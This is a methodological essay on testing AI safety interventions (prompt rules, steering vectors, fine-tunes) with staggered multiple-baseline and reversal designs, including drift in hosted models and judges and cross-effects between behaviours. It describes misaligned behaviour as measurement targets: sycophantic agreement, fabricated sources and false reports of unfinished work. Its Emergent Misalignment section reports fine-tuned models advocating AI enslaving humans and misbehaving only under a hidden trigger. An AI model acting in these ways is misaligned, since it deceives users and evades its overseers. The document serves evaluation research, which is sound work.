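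A tester who can copy an agent's memory can measure that memory's effect without staggering the intervention. Copying may be impossible if the memory contains customers' private data. Copying is also not enough when the intervention changes what goes into the memory, as a rule about what an agent may write down does. The team could replay old conversations with the rule in force, but real users would have responded differently to a different agent. A reversal also has a problem, because notes written under the rule remain after the team withdraws it. Introducing the rule to several separate agents at different times avoids both problems.

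### Hosted models

A hosted model runs on its supplier's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that the supplier can change the weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the address customers use. For the customer, these changes are coincidental events, and they are often unannounced.

In an early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. If a customer had added a rule against answering such questions between those dates, the rule would have appeared to work very well even if it had no effect. GPT-3.5's share rose from 2% to 8%. Some of the changes they recorded were partly due to formatting. The share of GPT-4's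 programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version added extra marks around its code, and 70% ran once the researchers removed them.

In their tests, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy at recognising prime numbers from 59.6% to 84.0% in March, but in June accuracy was 51.0% without the instruction and 51.1% with it. A side-by-side test in March would have correctly shown that the instruction helped, but that result would have been out of date by June. Teams can address this by repeating the test. A multiple baseline spread over months also gives some protection, because each later phase change tries the intervention on a newer version of the model. But if the third tier then shows no effect, the team won't know whether the tier or the model version is the reason.

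Another such change came in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) note in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the model kept the same name throughout.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that August and September, none of them intended:

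- From August 5, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, after a routine change in how the company spread its traffic.
- From August 25, a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. It affected two Opus models until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
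- A rewrite of the code that chooses each next word exposed an old compiler bug. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and undid the change for that model on September 4.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Faults like these could also mislead a multiple-baseline study, because they started on different dates and affected different models. They could bias a careless side-by-side test too, because once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, follow-up requests were likely to go there as well. If a tester ran each condition as one long conversation, only one condition might have been on the faulty servers. Randomising the order of requests therefore protects the comparison only if each request starts a new conversation.

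The newest measurements suggest that hosted models constantly undergo small changes. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names, four of which include a date and are supposed to remain unchanged. Each reply came with a code that OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration behind it. In 69,600 replies, they found between 37 and 223 different codes per name, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of the replies under its name. OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what the codes mean, and a new one might reflect only different hardware, so these figures measure changes in configuration and provide little evidence about behaviour.

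*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) comes closer to behaviour, because it tracked the probabilities that models assigned to words. Hourly queries turned up 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints (the addresses customers send requests to) and seven hosting companies. The researchers could not confirm most of them. They asked two of the companies, but neither would give details, and one said it makes changes regularly.

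Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public. A team using one of those models can download the weights and run its own copy, which makes a simple side-by-side test possible again. This costs more than renting, and the copy may not match the rented version. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes the model name on a hosted service as a claim that the customer cannot directly check.

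### Judges

A new version of a judge model is another coincidental event. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, isolated its effect by keeping the answers fixed and replacing only the judge. Some replacements made little difference, and accuracy on three sets of paired comparisons changed by at most about two percentage points between successive releases of one commercial judge family.

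Measuring accuracy alone can miss other changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judges score a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The newer Mistral judge gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals, though its written comments on each proposal were still specific. It could still tell good work from bad on 48 pieces of code review.

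An update like Mistral's could therefore flatten the scores for one behaviour and leave the others usable, even though the same judge scores them all. A judge's instructions can also affect its scores. *Who Drifted* (2026), which tries to separate drift in a system from drift in its judge, simulates a silent change of policy by telling the same judge model to be stricter.

A team can deal with judge changes without staggering anything. It can save every reply and have one judge rescore them all at the end, in random order and without knowing which phase each came from. If the team has to switch judges partway, Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on a fixed set of items, to check whether the new judge is merely harsher or more lenient, ranks the items differently, or has stopped distinguishing between them.

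### Live safeguards

Tests on copies cover only the prompts that someone thought to include. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, gives an example. After several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, the company added a line to its coding tool's system prompt on April 16 to limit the length of replies. Users were already complaining about the tool because of two earlier changes. While investigating, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the length limit on April 20. The side-by-side method worked once the evaluations were broad enough, but a team can't be sure in advance that its own evaluations are broad enough.

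Teams therefore also want to measure interventions in live use, where conditions change over time. Attackers find new tricks over the months, which is a maturation effect, and a product launch or news story can bring in different users on a particular date. A team can control for both by randomly choosing which users get the intervention. Few people would object to random assignment, or to a reversal, if the intervention were a limit on reply length. In the same Claude Code episode, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort on March 4 and restored it on April 7, which amounts to an unplanned ABA sequence on a live product.

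Removing a working safeguard, by contrast, exposes users to harm, and even a multiple-baseline design delays protection for some of them. Suppose the three tiers of the invented example were three products that received a safeguard at sessions 6, 11 and 16. They would go without it for 5, 10 and 15 sessions, or 30 of the 60 product-sessions. A randomised trial that withheld the safeguard from half of the users for the same 20 sessions would expose about as many people and could probably finish sooner.

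The ethical case for choosing staggering over a reversal is therefore strong, but the case for choosing it over a random trial is weak unless the team has to launch in stages anyway. Staged launches are fairly common. Engineers may be able to adapt only one product at a time, or a cautious team may want to check for side effects before going further. Users of the later products would then have waited regardless, and measuring all the products from the start does not make them worse off.

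### Outsiders who can't keep a copy

Auditors, regulators and academic researchers often have the least control over the system they are testing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) considers a user who can only send queries and read the replies, while the supplier may be fine-tuning the model, compressing it or rewriting its system prompt. Each of these changes is a coincidental event whose date the user doesn't know. Ristea and Mavroudis describe an auditor who examines a model before release and afterwards can't tell whether the public version is the same.

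An outsider can still run a side-by-side test of anything that goes into a prompt. The supplier's own safeguards, such as a new fine-tune or a filter on harmful requests, are harder to test because the supplier rarely offers the same model without them. If the supplier introduces a safeguard in different products or countries on different dates, an outsider who was already measuring all of them has the data for a multiple baseline. The outsider must get those dates from the supplier, though, because someone who infers them from sudden drops in the data can't then use the timing of the drops as evidence that the safeguard caused them.

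### Choosing a design

A team can read the table below from the top and use the first design whose condition holds. If none does, for instance because the change is irreversible and there is only one place to introduce it, the team has to rely on a before-and-after comparison, which gives weaker evidence.

| Design | Condition that selects it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side test | The tester can run the system with and without the intervention over the same period, from the same starting state, and without exposing users to harm | A system-prompt rule on a frozen copy, or on a hosted model with requests in random order |
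| Reversal | Only one condition can run at a time, but the tester can withdraw the intervention safely and its effect then stops | A default setting that applies to everyone who uses a service |
| Multiple baseline | Only one condition can run at a time in each place, withdrawal is impossible, harmful or leaves effects behind, and the tester can start the intervention in at least three places at well-separated times | A safeguard that reaches three products in turn, or a rule about what agents may write in their memory |

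## Staggering an intervention across behaviours

A team that needs three tiers can usually find them among a single model's many behaviours, without a second product or training run. But those behaviours share the same weights and prompt, and experiments from 2026 suggest that, at least with steering vectors, a change aimed at one behaviour will rarely leave the others as flat as they were in the invented example.

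### Aiming at one behaviour

System-prompt rules are the easiest intervention to target at a single behaviour. The three rules in the invented example could come from one template, such as "Never do X. When the situation comes up, do Y instead." The first rule might tell the assistant never to agree with a claim it has reason to think false, and to give the correct information instead. The other two rules should match it in length, format and position in the prompt, because each of these can affect how well a model follows a rule.

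Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models blocks of 10 to 160 rules for writing a short essay, and varied the block's format and whether it went in the system prompt or the user's message. With 160 rules, moving the block to the user's message raised the share of rules that Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's share by 8.7. Writing 40 rules as prose instead of plain lines lowered Gemini Flash's share by 18 points and barely changed the other four models' shares. A team that changed the format or position between its first rule and its second would be testing that change as well as the new rule.

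For steering vectors, the usual recipe is the difference of means. Researchers run the model on prompts that express a behaviour and on prompts that suppress it, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, applied this recipe to 67 behaviours in three open models. The behaviours ranged from giving minimal answers to detecting harmful intent. They scaled each vector v to the same length and added it at one fixed layer of each model, so that the activation h at that layer became

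h′ = h + α n̄ v

Here α is the strength of the steering, and n̄ is a constant that puts strengths at different layers on a common scale. The same α can be mild for one behaviour and far too strong for another. Ong and colleagues therefore looked for the widest range of strengths for each vector at which the model still wrote coherent text. A team could use a similar rule to set its three strengths, which is easier to defend than using one value for all three.

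A fine-tune needs one batch of examples per behaviour. The first batch might hold 500 conversations in which a user says something false and the assistant corrects it, the second 500 in which the assistant admits that it can't confirm a source, and the third 500 in which it reports honestly that a task is unfinished. The team should produce all three batches in the same way and train on them with the same settings. Even then, the tiers don't start from the same model, because the second batch trains one that the first has already changed.

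### One intervention or three?

Each rule appears in only one tier, so the team repeats its method for creating an intervention rather than the intervention itself. The staggered pattern therefore supports the method better than it supports any single rule.

A template can also work better for some behaviours than others, since even simple instructions differ a lot in difficulty. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o was given instructions one at a time. It obeyed a ban on commas every time, but an instruction about the count of a specific character only 62% of the time. If the team's second rule fails, the template may be unsuitable for that kind of behaviour, or the team may have filled it in badly, and they can't tell which from the data. Rewording the second rule until it works would hide the problem, because the tiers would no longer share a template. It's safer to write all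 three rules before the first session and report any later change as a new intervention.

Steering vectors work for some behaviours and not others. Ong and colleagues accepted a vector only if it significantly moved its target behaviour in the intended direction on at least one of six sets of prompts and didn't significantly move it the wrong way on any of them. Of the 67 behaviours, 52 had a vector that passed in each Gemma model, and 47 did in Qwen2.5-7B. If a team picked three of the 67 behaviours at random, the chance that all three had a working vector would be about 46% for either Gemma model and 34% for Qwen.

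Most teams would try out their vectors first and drop the failures. This is sensible, but an experiment on vectors that already worked in a trial can't show that the recipe for making them is reliable. It can still show that the changes come when the team introduces each vector, and what else the vectors do. The team should report how many vectors it dropped, and keep the trial prompts separate from those it uses in the sessions.

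### Measures with room to move

A behaviour that is already rare makes a poor tier. Suppose the assistant fabricated sources in 2% of replies, or about 4 times in a session of 200 prompts. Around 9% of sessions would have one fabrication or none by chance alone, so a real improvement would be hard to spot quickly. A rate near zero is also useless for the across-tier comparison, since it would probably stay near zero whatever a model update did. The rate also shouldn't be so high that it cannot get worse, because cross-effects can go in either direction.

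Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark that tests five ways of building and applying steering vectors on three small open models, using 18 datasets on nine aspects of safety. Steering against social bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, and they suspect that the models' scores were already high. They didn't test steering towards refusing harmful requests, partly because the models already complied with fewer than 5% of them.

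Before it starts, a team can check that each failure happens often enough for a reduction to show. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, ran a similar check when assembling 1,446 constraints from real conversations, such as "All responses must be snarky." They generated replies to 100 tasks without stating the constraint, and kept it only if each of three judge models found that at least 70% of the replies broke it. That threshold would exclude all three behaviours in the invented example, so a safety team would have to set a lower one or write harder test prompts. Harder prompts raise the starting failure rate, but that rate no longer estimates how often ordinary users encounter the failure.

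The judge's errors also limit how far the measured failure rate can fall. The judge model that Canaverde and colleagues chose caught 98.8% of replies written to break a constraint, but also rejected 11.5% of replies written to obey one. The researchers checked only a subset by hand, so some of those rejected replies may really have broken the constraint. With such a judge, a rule that eliminated every failure would still leave a measured rate of about 12%.

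Each behaviour needs its own scoring rubric, and preferably its own call to the judge. Ong and colleagues used a separate prompt for each of their 67 behaviours, all built on one template. Each prompt contained a one-sentence definition of the behaviour, the user's request, the model's reply and, for most behaviours, four rating levels with a worked example of each. The judge then gave a single rating. A judge's scores can be badly wrong when it checks many things together. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, cites a case from *When Instructions Multiply* in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. A judge model's scores implied that 66% of the replies followed all ten, but a program that checked the instructions found that only 21% did.

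Separate rubrics can still overlap. If a user claims that a drug is harmless and the assistant agrees, citing a trial that never took place, the reply could count both as agreement with a false claim and as a fabricated source. A rule that stopped the agreement would then lower both rates, and the drop in fabricated sources would look like a cross-effect because the team had counted the same replies twice. Using separate prompts for each behaviour reduces this risk. Overlap isn't the main reason for the cross-effects Ong and colleagues found, since similar wording in their rubrics explained only a few per cent of the variation.

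The team should also measure behaviours it wants to keep, because an intervention could eliminate fabricated sources by making the assistant refuse to cite anything, or eliminate agreement with false claims by making it dispute everything. Steering vectors can cause such failures. Siu and colleagues note that pushing a model towards refusal is known to make it refuse harmless requests as well.

### What a later phase change does to earlier tiers

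With three behaviours and three rules, there are nine effects to consider, only three of them intended.

| Phase change | Agreement with false claims | Fabricated sources | False reports of finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 6: rule on false claims | Intended effect | Could disturb the baseline | Could disturb the baseline |
| Session 11: rule on sources | Could alter an earlier result | Intended effect | Could disturb the baseline |
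| Session 16: rule on finished work | Could alter an earlier result | Could alter an earlier result | Intended effect |

The effects below the diagonal come too late to explain the drop at session 6, but they can change the final result. If agreement with false claims rose from 12% to 20% when the team added the rule on sources, the first rule would still have worked, but less well with the added rule than alone.

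Every rule in a prompt competes with the others for the model's attention. Research on how many rules a model can follow at once grew quickly after 2025, when Jaroslawicz and colleagues published IFScale, a benchmark in which a model must write a business report containing up to 500 given words. Kutomanov reports that the best of 20 models included 68% of the words when asked for all 500. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored the same outputs for 24 model configurations and found compliance between 7% and 69%.

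Safety prompts don't need 500 rules, but models also break rules when given far fewer. In Eliav's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of replies when there were 10 rules, 75% when there were 20, 24% when there were 40, and none when there were 80. Some decline is expected because a reply that must obey more rules has more chances to break one. But if the rules were equally hard and didn't interfere with each other, the rate with 40 rules would be about 77%, not 24%. The added rules were mostly easier than the original ones, so interference seems to account for much of the gap.

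Adding three rules to a short prompt is unlikely to matter much. Kutomanov found that GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, could apply about 37 or 38 simple word-replacement rules before its accuracy fell below 95%. According to *AGENTIF* (2025), instructions for AI agents contain about 12 constraints on average, and models do worse as the number rises. A team whose prompt already contains 40 rules has more reason to worry.

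How well a model follows a rule also depends on the kind of rule and its place in the list. Kutomanov describes a 2026 study by Mittal in which models had to meet requirements on the form of their answers while doing a second task. Compliance fell most for requirements about the end of an answer and hardly at all for prohibitions, which is mildly encouraging because many safety rules are prohibitions. Kutomanov also cites work by Li and colleagues in which GPT-4 favoured required words early in a list and Llama 3 8B favoured later ones. If the team puts each new rule at the top, the earlier rules move down, which may change how well the model follows them.

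Canaverde and colleagues came closest to testing staggered rules directly. In conversations of 50 turns, they gave models either three constraints at the start, or one at the start and two more at intervals of five or ten turns. Between the first and last turns, average accuracy fell by 38% when the constraints came together and by 63% when they came one at a time. The comparison is unfair because a reply counted as correct only if it met every constraint in force, and the staggered conversations began with just one. But even after the third constraint was added, models did worse in the staggered conversations than in those with all three from the start.

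This matters most for agents whose operators add rules partway through long sessions. In the invented example, every test starts a new conversation with all the current rules in the system prompt, so the model doesn't have to recover a rule from many turns back.

If the team adds a second steering vector at the same layer, the model receives the sum of the two. Two perpendicular vectors of equal strength add up to a vector 1.41 times as large as either alone, and three add up to one 1.73 times as large. If the team set each strength just below the point where the model's text becomes incoherent, the sum could therefore pass that point at the second or third phase change, and every behaviour would then shift at once.

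According to earlier work that Ong and colleagues cite, vectors can also interfere at modest strengths, and making them orthogonal doesn't prevent it. Their own results include a pair of behaviours for which the order of the tiers would matter. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. If a team treated thoroughness first, disclosure would rise before the team had treated it. Adding the disclosure vector later would then undo part of the gain in thoroughness.

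Later fine-tuning can erode what earlier training achieved. Siu and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety made safety-trained models more toxic, less fair or less safe overall. Examples about unfinished tasks have little to do with users' false claims, so training on them might similarly weaken the model's habit of correcting those claims. If it did, the team would see the first rate start to climb during the second round of training.

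### How often steering one behaviour changes another

Ong and colleagues give the most complete answer so far, because they measured how each working vector affected all 67 behaviours. Take the effect of steering towards thoroughness on how often a model discloses uncertainty. They picked five evenly spaced strengths from the thoroughness vector's range and generated four replies at each strength to each of 96 prompts. A judge model scored every reply for disclosure of uncertainty on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line through the 20 scores, whose slope gives the change in score per unit of strength. The entry for the pair is the average of the 96 slopes, which they then multiplied by the width of the range:

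Δ = w × (β₁ + β₂ + … + β₉₆) / 96

where w is the width of the range and each β is one prompt's slope. The experiment took about 128,000 replies per model.

After correcting for the number of tests, they found significant cross-effects in 33% of the pairs they tested in the smaller Gemma model and about 50% in the other two models. A typical vector therefore affected 22 to 33 behaviours besides its own. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, and the largest was just over one point. Random vectors, used as a control, moved scores by only about 0.007.

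The median is probably larger than the typical disturbance in a multiple-baseline study. Each range of strengths runs from steering against a behaviour to steering towards it, whereas a phase change goes only from no steering to steering in one direction. If the range is symmetrical and the response is roughly linear in steering strength, the relevant effect is about half as large, or 0.10 to 0.13 points.

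Choosing the behaviours carefully could help. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, but steering towards detecting harmful intent affected only 9. The size of a cross-effect depended much more on which behaviour was affected than on which vector caused it. Some behaviours seem to change whichever vector the team applies, so their baselines will be hard to keep flat.

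One pattern explained about 64% of the variation in each model's table of effects. In this pattern, vectors that increased initiative and depth of explanation tended to make answers less concise, and vice versa. Length accounted for at most 19% of the effects, so it doesn't fully explain the pattern. The researchers found no pattern this dominant in ordinary text from the same models, where the leading one explained at most 10%. About half of the significant effects hardly changed when the researchers removed the shared pattern, so a team can't avoid cross-effects just by keeping its answers equally elaborate.

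Checking whether two vectors point in similar directions, as some earlier researchers did, doesn't predict interference well. Similarity explained at most 23% of the variation. It can't do much better, because it is the same in both directions, while vector A's effect on behaviour B often differs from vector B's effect on behaviour A. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign, like thoroughness and uncertainty. Ong and colleagues predicted interference more successfully by estimating how later layers would change a vector's push. For the largest effects it predicted, this method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, against 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

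These are effects on a judge model's scores. A second judge from another model family ranked replies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93, but a human rater's rankings met the researchers' standard for agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviours. It seems well supported that cross-effects are widespread, but the exact size of any one effect is less certain.

### Hallucination and bias

Siu and colleagues looked at fewer targets but used established safety tests. They summarise the side effects of a vector as its entanglement:

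Entanglement = √( (1/N) × Σ (score with steering − score without)² )

The sum runs over the N datasets outside the aspect of safety that the vector targets. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out. If steering raised one score by 20 points, lowered another by 20 and left two unchanged, the average change would be zero but the entanglement would be about 14 points. Squaring also removes the direction of each change, so a team needs the change on each dataset to tell whether the model got better or worse.

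Successful steering against hallucination usually had few side effects, but there were large exceptions. Steering that reduced contradictions between a model's answer and the text it had been given shifted Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Across models, the political shifts from hallucination steering ranged from 28% leftward to 25% rightward. Llama also became more biased, did worse on moral dilemmas and complied with more harmful requests, even in a version that applied the steering vector only to selected prompts.

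The vector's side effects also depended on its recipe. Two recipes made Llama less likely to invent unsupported facts, but one also reduced contradictions with the supplied text while the other increased them. This is another reason to use the same recipe in every tier. If the recipes differ, the side effects may too, and the team can't assume that what it learns about which behaviours one vector affects will apply to the next.

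Steering against bias had small benefits and unpredictable side effects. It changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen, and in Qwen reducing one kind of bias could worsen another. A team studying bias might use both kinds as tiers, so it should first check whether reducing one worsens the other. Across all targets, reasoning was the most stable, with entanglement below 2%, while social behaviours such as sycophancy were among the most easily disturbed.

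### Prompts compared with steering and fine-tuning

A team that can use either a rule or a vector should probably start with the rule. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods of making two Gemma-2 models express a chosen concept in their answers. They averaged eleven measures of side effects, covering language quality, general ability, and safety and reliability. On each model, any steering method that produced stronger expression of the concept than the best prompting method they tested also caused greater side effects overall.

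Some of their results for the smaller model appear below. All three scores are on a scale from 0 to 2, and the changes are relative to the unmodified model.

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| One fixed prompt with the concept filled in | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
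| A-PSR, the steering method with the largest gain | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts instead of 50) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

The fixed prompt is closest to the template in the invented example. It worked less well than the tailored prompt and reduced relevance more, so requiring identical wording in every tier may have drawbacks. The difference-of-means vector, built with the method Ong and colleagues used, did poorly on all three measures considering how little it achieved.

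The comparison has limits for safety work because these models are small and getting a model to bring up a concept is a different task from getting it to stop fabricating sources. Most of the side-effect measures concern general quality, so we can't use them to estimate how often a rule aimed at one safety behaviour shifts another. Ong and colleagues' table seems to have no equivalent for system-prompt rules.

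### Fine-tunes that spread

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned model sometimes responded to questions unrelated to code by giving malicious advice or arguing that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with almost none of the original model's.

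When the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, the model trained on them gave ordinary answers to the unrelated questions, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain the result. The original model seems to have learned something more general from helping users who hadn't asked for a vulnerability and didn't know they were getting one. The effects of a team's honest examples could spread in a similar way, which might be welcome but would still disturb the baselines of the behaviours the team hadn't trained yet.

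Cross-effects can also go unnoticed. In another version of the experiment, the model wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger, and its other misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger. A team that ran its baseline prompts without the trigger would have seen flat rates and concluded that the training had not affected other behaviours.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, got models to learn only the narrow task by adding a penalty for changing their behaviour elsewhere. They found that the general form of misalignment fitted the training data better and was more stable, which may be why models tend to learn it without the penalty.

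### The odds of three undisturbed baselines

In a design with three tiers, the first intervention can disturb the baselines of the second and third behaviours, and the second intervention can disturb the baseline of the third. Suppose a team uses steering vectors and picks pairs typical of those that Ong and colleagues tested. If each of these three cross-effects is absent with probability 0.67, as in the smaller Gemma model, the chance that all three are absent is 0.67³, or 0.30. If the probability is 0.50, as in the other two models, the chance is 0.125. A fourth tier raises the number of cross-effects to six and lowers these chances to 0.09 and 0.016.

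The multiplication assumes that the cross-effects are independent, but the dominant shared pattern makes this doubtful. If all three behaviours become more common as answers get more elaborate, their cross-effects will tend to occur together, and the chance of none will be higher than the product. It could be as high as 0.67 or 0.50 if they always occurred together. In principle, it could be close to zero if the absence of one cross-effect made the others more likely.

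Most of these disturbances would be small. The typical effect of 0.10 to 0.13 points is about 4% of the judge's scale range. If we treat that very roughly as four percentage points in the invented example, the team could barely distinguish it from chance by comparing five sessions with the next five. It would also be far smaller than the drops of 17 to 28 percentage points that the rules produced.

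Large cross-effects are rarer but a more serious problem. In the two larger models, the strongest tenth of the significant effects, or about 5% of all the pairs tested, exceeded about 0.76 points. On the same rough conversion, that is a shift of at least 13 percentage points at a phase change. Assuming independence again, the chance that at least one of the three relevant cross-effects is this large is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The team could easily mistake a shift of that size in an untreated behaviour for the effect of a rule it hadn't yet added.

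## What can be concluded when the behaviours are not independent

If behaviours in a model are as closely linked as Ong and colleagues found with steering vectors, many teams will see a behaviour change before the intervention is applied to it. Researchers usually treat such a change as a sign that an outside event has interfered. In *On resolving ambiguities of the multiple-baseline design*, Kazdin and Kopel (1975) pointed out that this reading rests on two assumptions that are in tension. Slocum and colleagues explain that the intervention's effects must stay in one tier, or the researcher will blame a real effect on an outside event. The researcher must also assume that outside events affect several tiers, because the effect of an event that reached only one would be credited to the intervention.

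A rule against agreeing with false claims might make an assistant more careful about everything it writes, and a supplier might release an update that fixes only one failure.

Ledford (2018), in *Single Case Research Methodology*, says that before they start, researchers must predict that the first assumption will hold. The behaviours must be "functionally independent", so that treating one does not change the others. They must also be "functionally similar", so that the same kind of intervention works on each. Meeting both conditions can be hard. A child who learns to read some words may pick up similar words that nobody has taught yet, but spelling, addition and reciting a poem are so different that one teaching method may not suit them all. Flores and Ganz (2007) met both conditions with three reading skills: drawing inferences from statements, using facts and completing analogies. All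 four of their pupils improved on each skill only once lessons on it began.

### When fabricated sources fall too early

Suppose the invented example had gone differently at session 6. The team adds the first rule, and agreement with false claims falls from 40% to 12%, as before. But fabricated sources also fall, from 30% to 22%, five sessions before the team adds the rule against them. False reports of finished work stay at 25%.

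The 8-point drop is too large to attribute to chance, since its standard error is about two points with 1,000 prompts in each block of five sessions. The rule on false claims may have had a cross-effect, the judge may have become more lenient about sources, or the supplier may have updated the model. The flat rate of false reports rules out any cause that would have changed all three behaviours, but each of these three explanations could have affected only two.

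Waiting for session 11 won't do much to distinguish the three explanations, because under all of them fabricated sources will stay near 22% until the second rule is introduced and then fall further. Two extra tests can do so.

| Cause of the early drop in fabricated sources | If one judge rescores all the saved replies | If the team removes the first rule from a copy of the current model |
|---|---|---|
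| Cross-effect of the first rule | The drop remains | The rate returns to 30% |
| Changed judge | The drop disappears | The rate stays at 22% |
| Model update | The drop remains | The rate stays at 22% |

The causes can also combine. If the rate returned only to 26% when the team removed the rule, the rule would account for about half of the drop, and the team would still have to explain the rest.

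### Three equations and four unknowns

Let Mᵢⱼ be the effect on behaviour j of the intervention aimed at behaviour i, and let h be a change that an outside event makes equally to every behaviour. At the first phase change, tier j moves by M₁ⱼ + h. With agreement as behaviour 1, fabricated sources as 2 and false reports as 3, the altered example gives

M₁₁ + h = −28

M₁₂ + h = −8

M₁₃ + h = 0

There are three equations and four unknowns, so every value of h gives a solution. The table shows three of them, in percentage points.

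| Outside event (h) | Rule's effect on agreement | Rule's effect on fabricated sources | Rule's effect on false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −28 | −8 | 0 |
| −8 | −20 | 0 | +8 |
| −28 | 0 | +20 | +28 |

The last row is far-fetched because the rule would have to have done nothing to its own target and made the other two behaviours much worse, at the same time as an update improved all three. The second row also requires a coincidence, because the rule would have to raise false reports by exactly as much as the event lowered them. Most people would therefore choose the first row, and so assume that the first rule doesn't affect false reports (M₁₃ = 0). This assumption makes false reports a control tier for this phase change.

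A dedicated control tier puts that assumption on a firmer footing, because the team can choose the behaviour for the purpose and never has to treat it. Suppose the team also measures how often the assistant reveals personal details from a document, which starts at 20%. If the rule has no effect on this behaviour and the outside event affects it as much as the others, its change equals h. The team can then find each effect of the rule by subtraction:

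M₁ⱼ = (change in tier j) − (change in the control tier)

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. If the control tier stays at 20%, h is 0, and the rule lowered fabricated sources by 8 points. If the control tier falls to 12%, h is −8, so the rule had no effect on fabricated sources. It also raised false reports by 8 points, but the outside event offset that rise. The subtraction makes the estimate noisier because chance affects both tiers. The standard error for fabricated sources rises from about 2 points to 2.7, so an 8-point effect would still be detectable.

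Over the whole experiment, three phase changes in three tiers give nine equations. There are twelve unknowns, because each phase change brings three effects and possibly its own outside event. The control tier adds the three missing equations, but only if none of the three rules affects it. (The effects of the second and third rules are then their effects on a model that already has the earlier ones, which may differ from what each would do alone.)

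A control tier's cross-effect can be nonzero as long as the team knows its size. If an earlier test showed that the first rule lowers fabricated sources by 8 points, the team can put −8 into the second equation and get h = 0 without a fourth behaviour.

### If the outside event affects tiers unequally

The solution fails if h differs between tiers. Write hⱼ for the event's effect on tier j and h_c for its effect on the control tier. The subtraction then gives

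M₁ⱼ + (hⱼ − h_c)

and the team can't separate the two parts. Suppose an update makes the model more careful about facts, which lowers fabricated sources by 8 points and doesn't affect its handling of personal details. The control tier stays flat, and the team wrongly credits its first rule with the 8 points.

Adding control tiers doesn't make the equations solvable, because each tier adds its own unknown h, but it can show how unevenly the outside event affected the behaviours. If fabricated sources fell by 8 points and three control tiers fell by 1, 3 and 8 points, subtracting each control's fall in turn would give estimates of 7, 5 and 0 points for the rule's effect. The true effect could lie outside that range, but reporting the range is more honest than reporting one figure based on whichever control tier the team happened to pick.

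Kazdin and Kopel's contradiction arises again when the team picks its control tier, which must not respond to the rules but must respond to outside events such as a model update. At least with steering vectors, the size of a cross-effect depends mostly on the affected behaviour, so a behaviour that no vector changes may be hard to change by any means. It would then not change after a model update either. If the team has access to older versions of the model, it can check for this by running the same prompts on several of them, without any of the new rules, and looking for a control behaviour whose rate changed between versions about as much as the rates of the behaviours it plans to treat.

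### Measuring cross-effects on a copy

Ledford cites Kazdin and Kopel, along with other authors, for the view that three or four tiers are generally enough if the effect repeats reliably. That advice is easy to follow with an AI model, which has plenty of behaviours, but an extra tier is also one more place for cross-effects to appear. The textbook has more specific advice for behaviours that may change together:

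- Check earlier research, or teach the skills in turn to people outside the study to see whether learning spreads.
- Use more than three behaviours.
- Choose another design or combine two.
- Briefly withdraw the intervention, if the behaviours are reversible.

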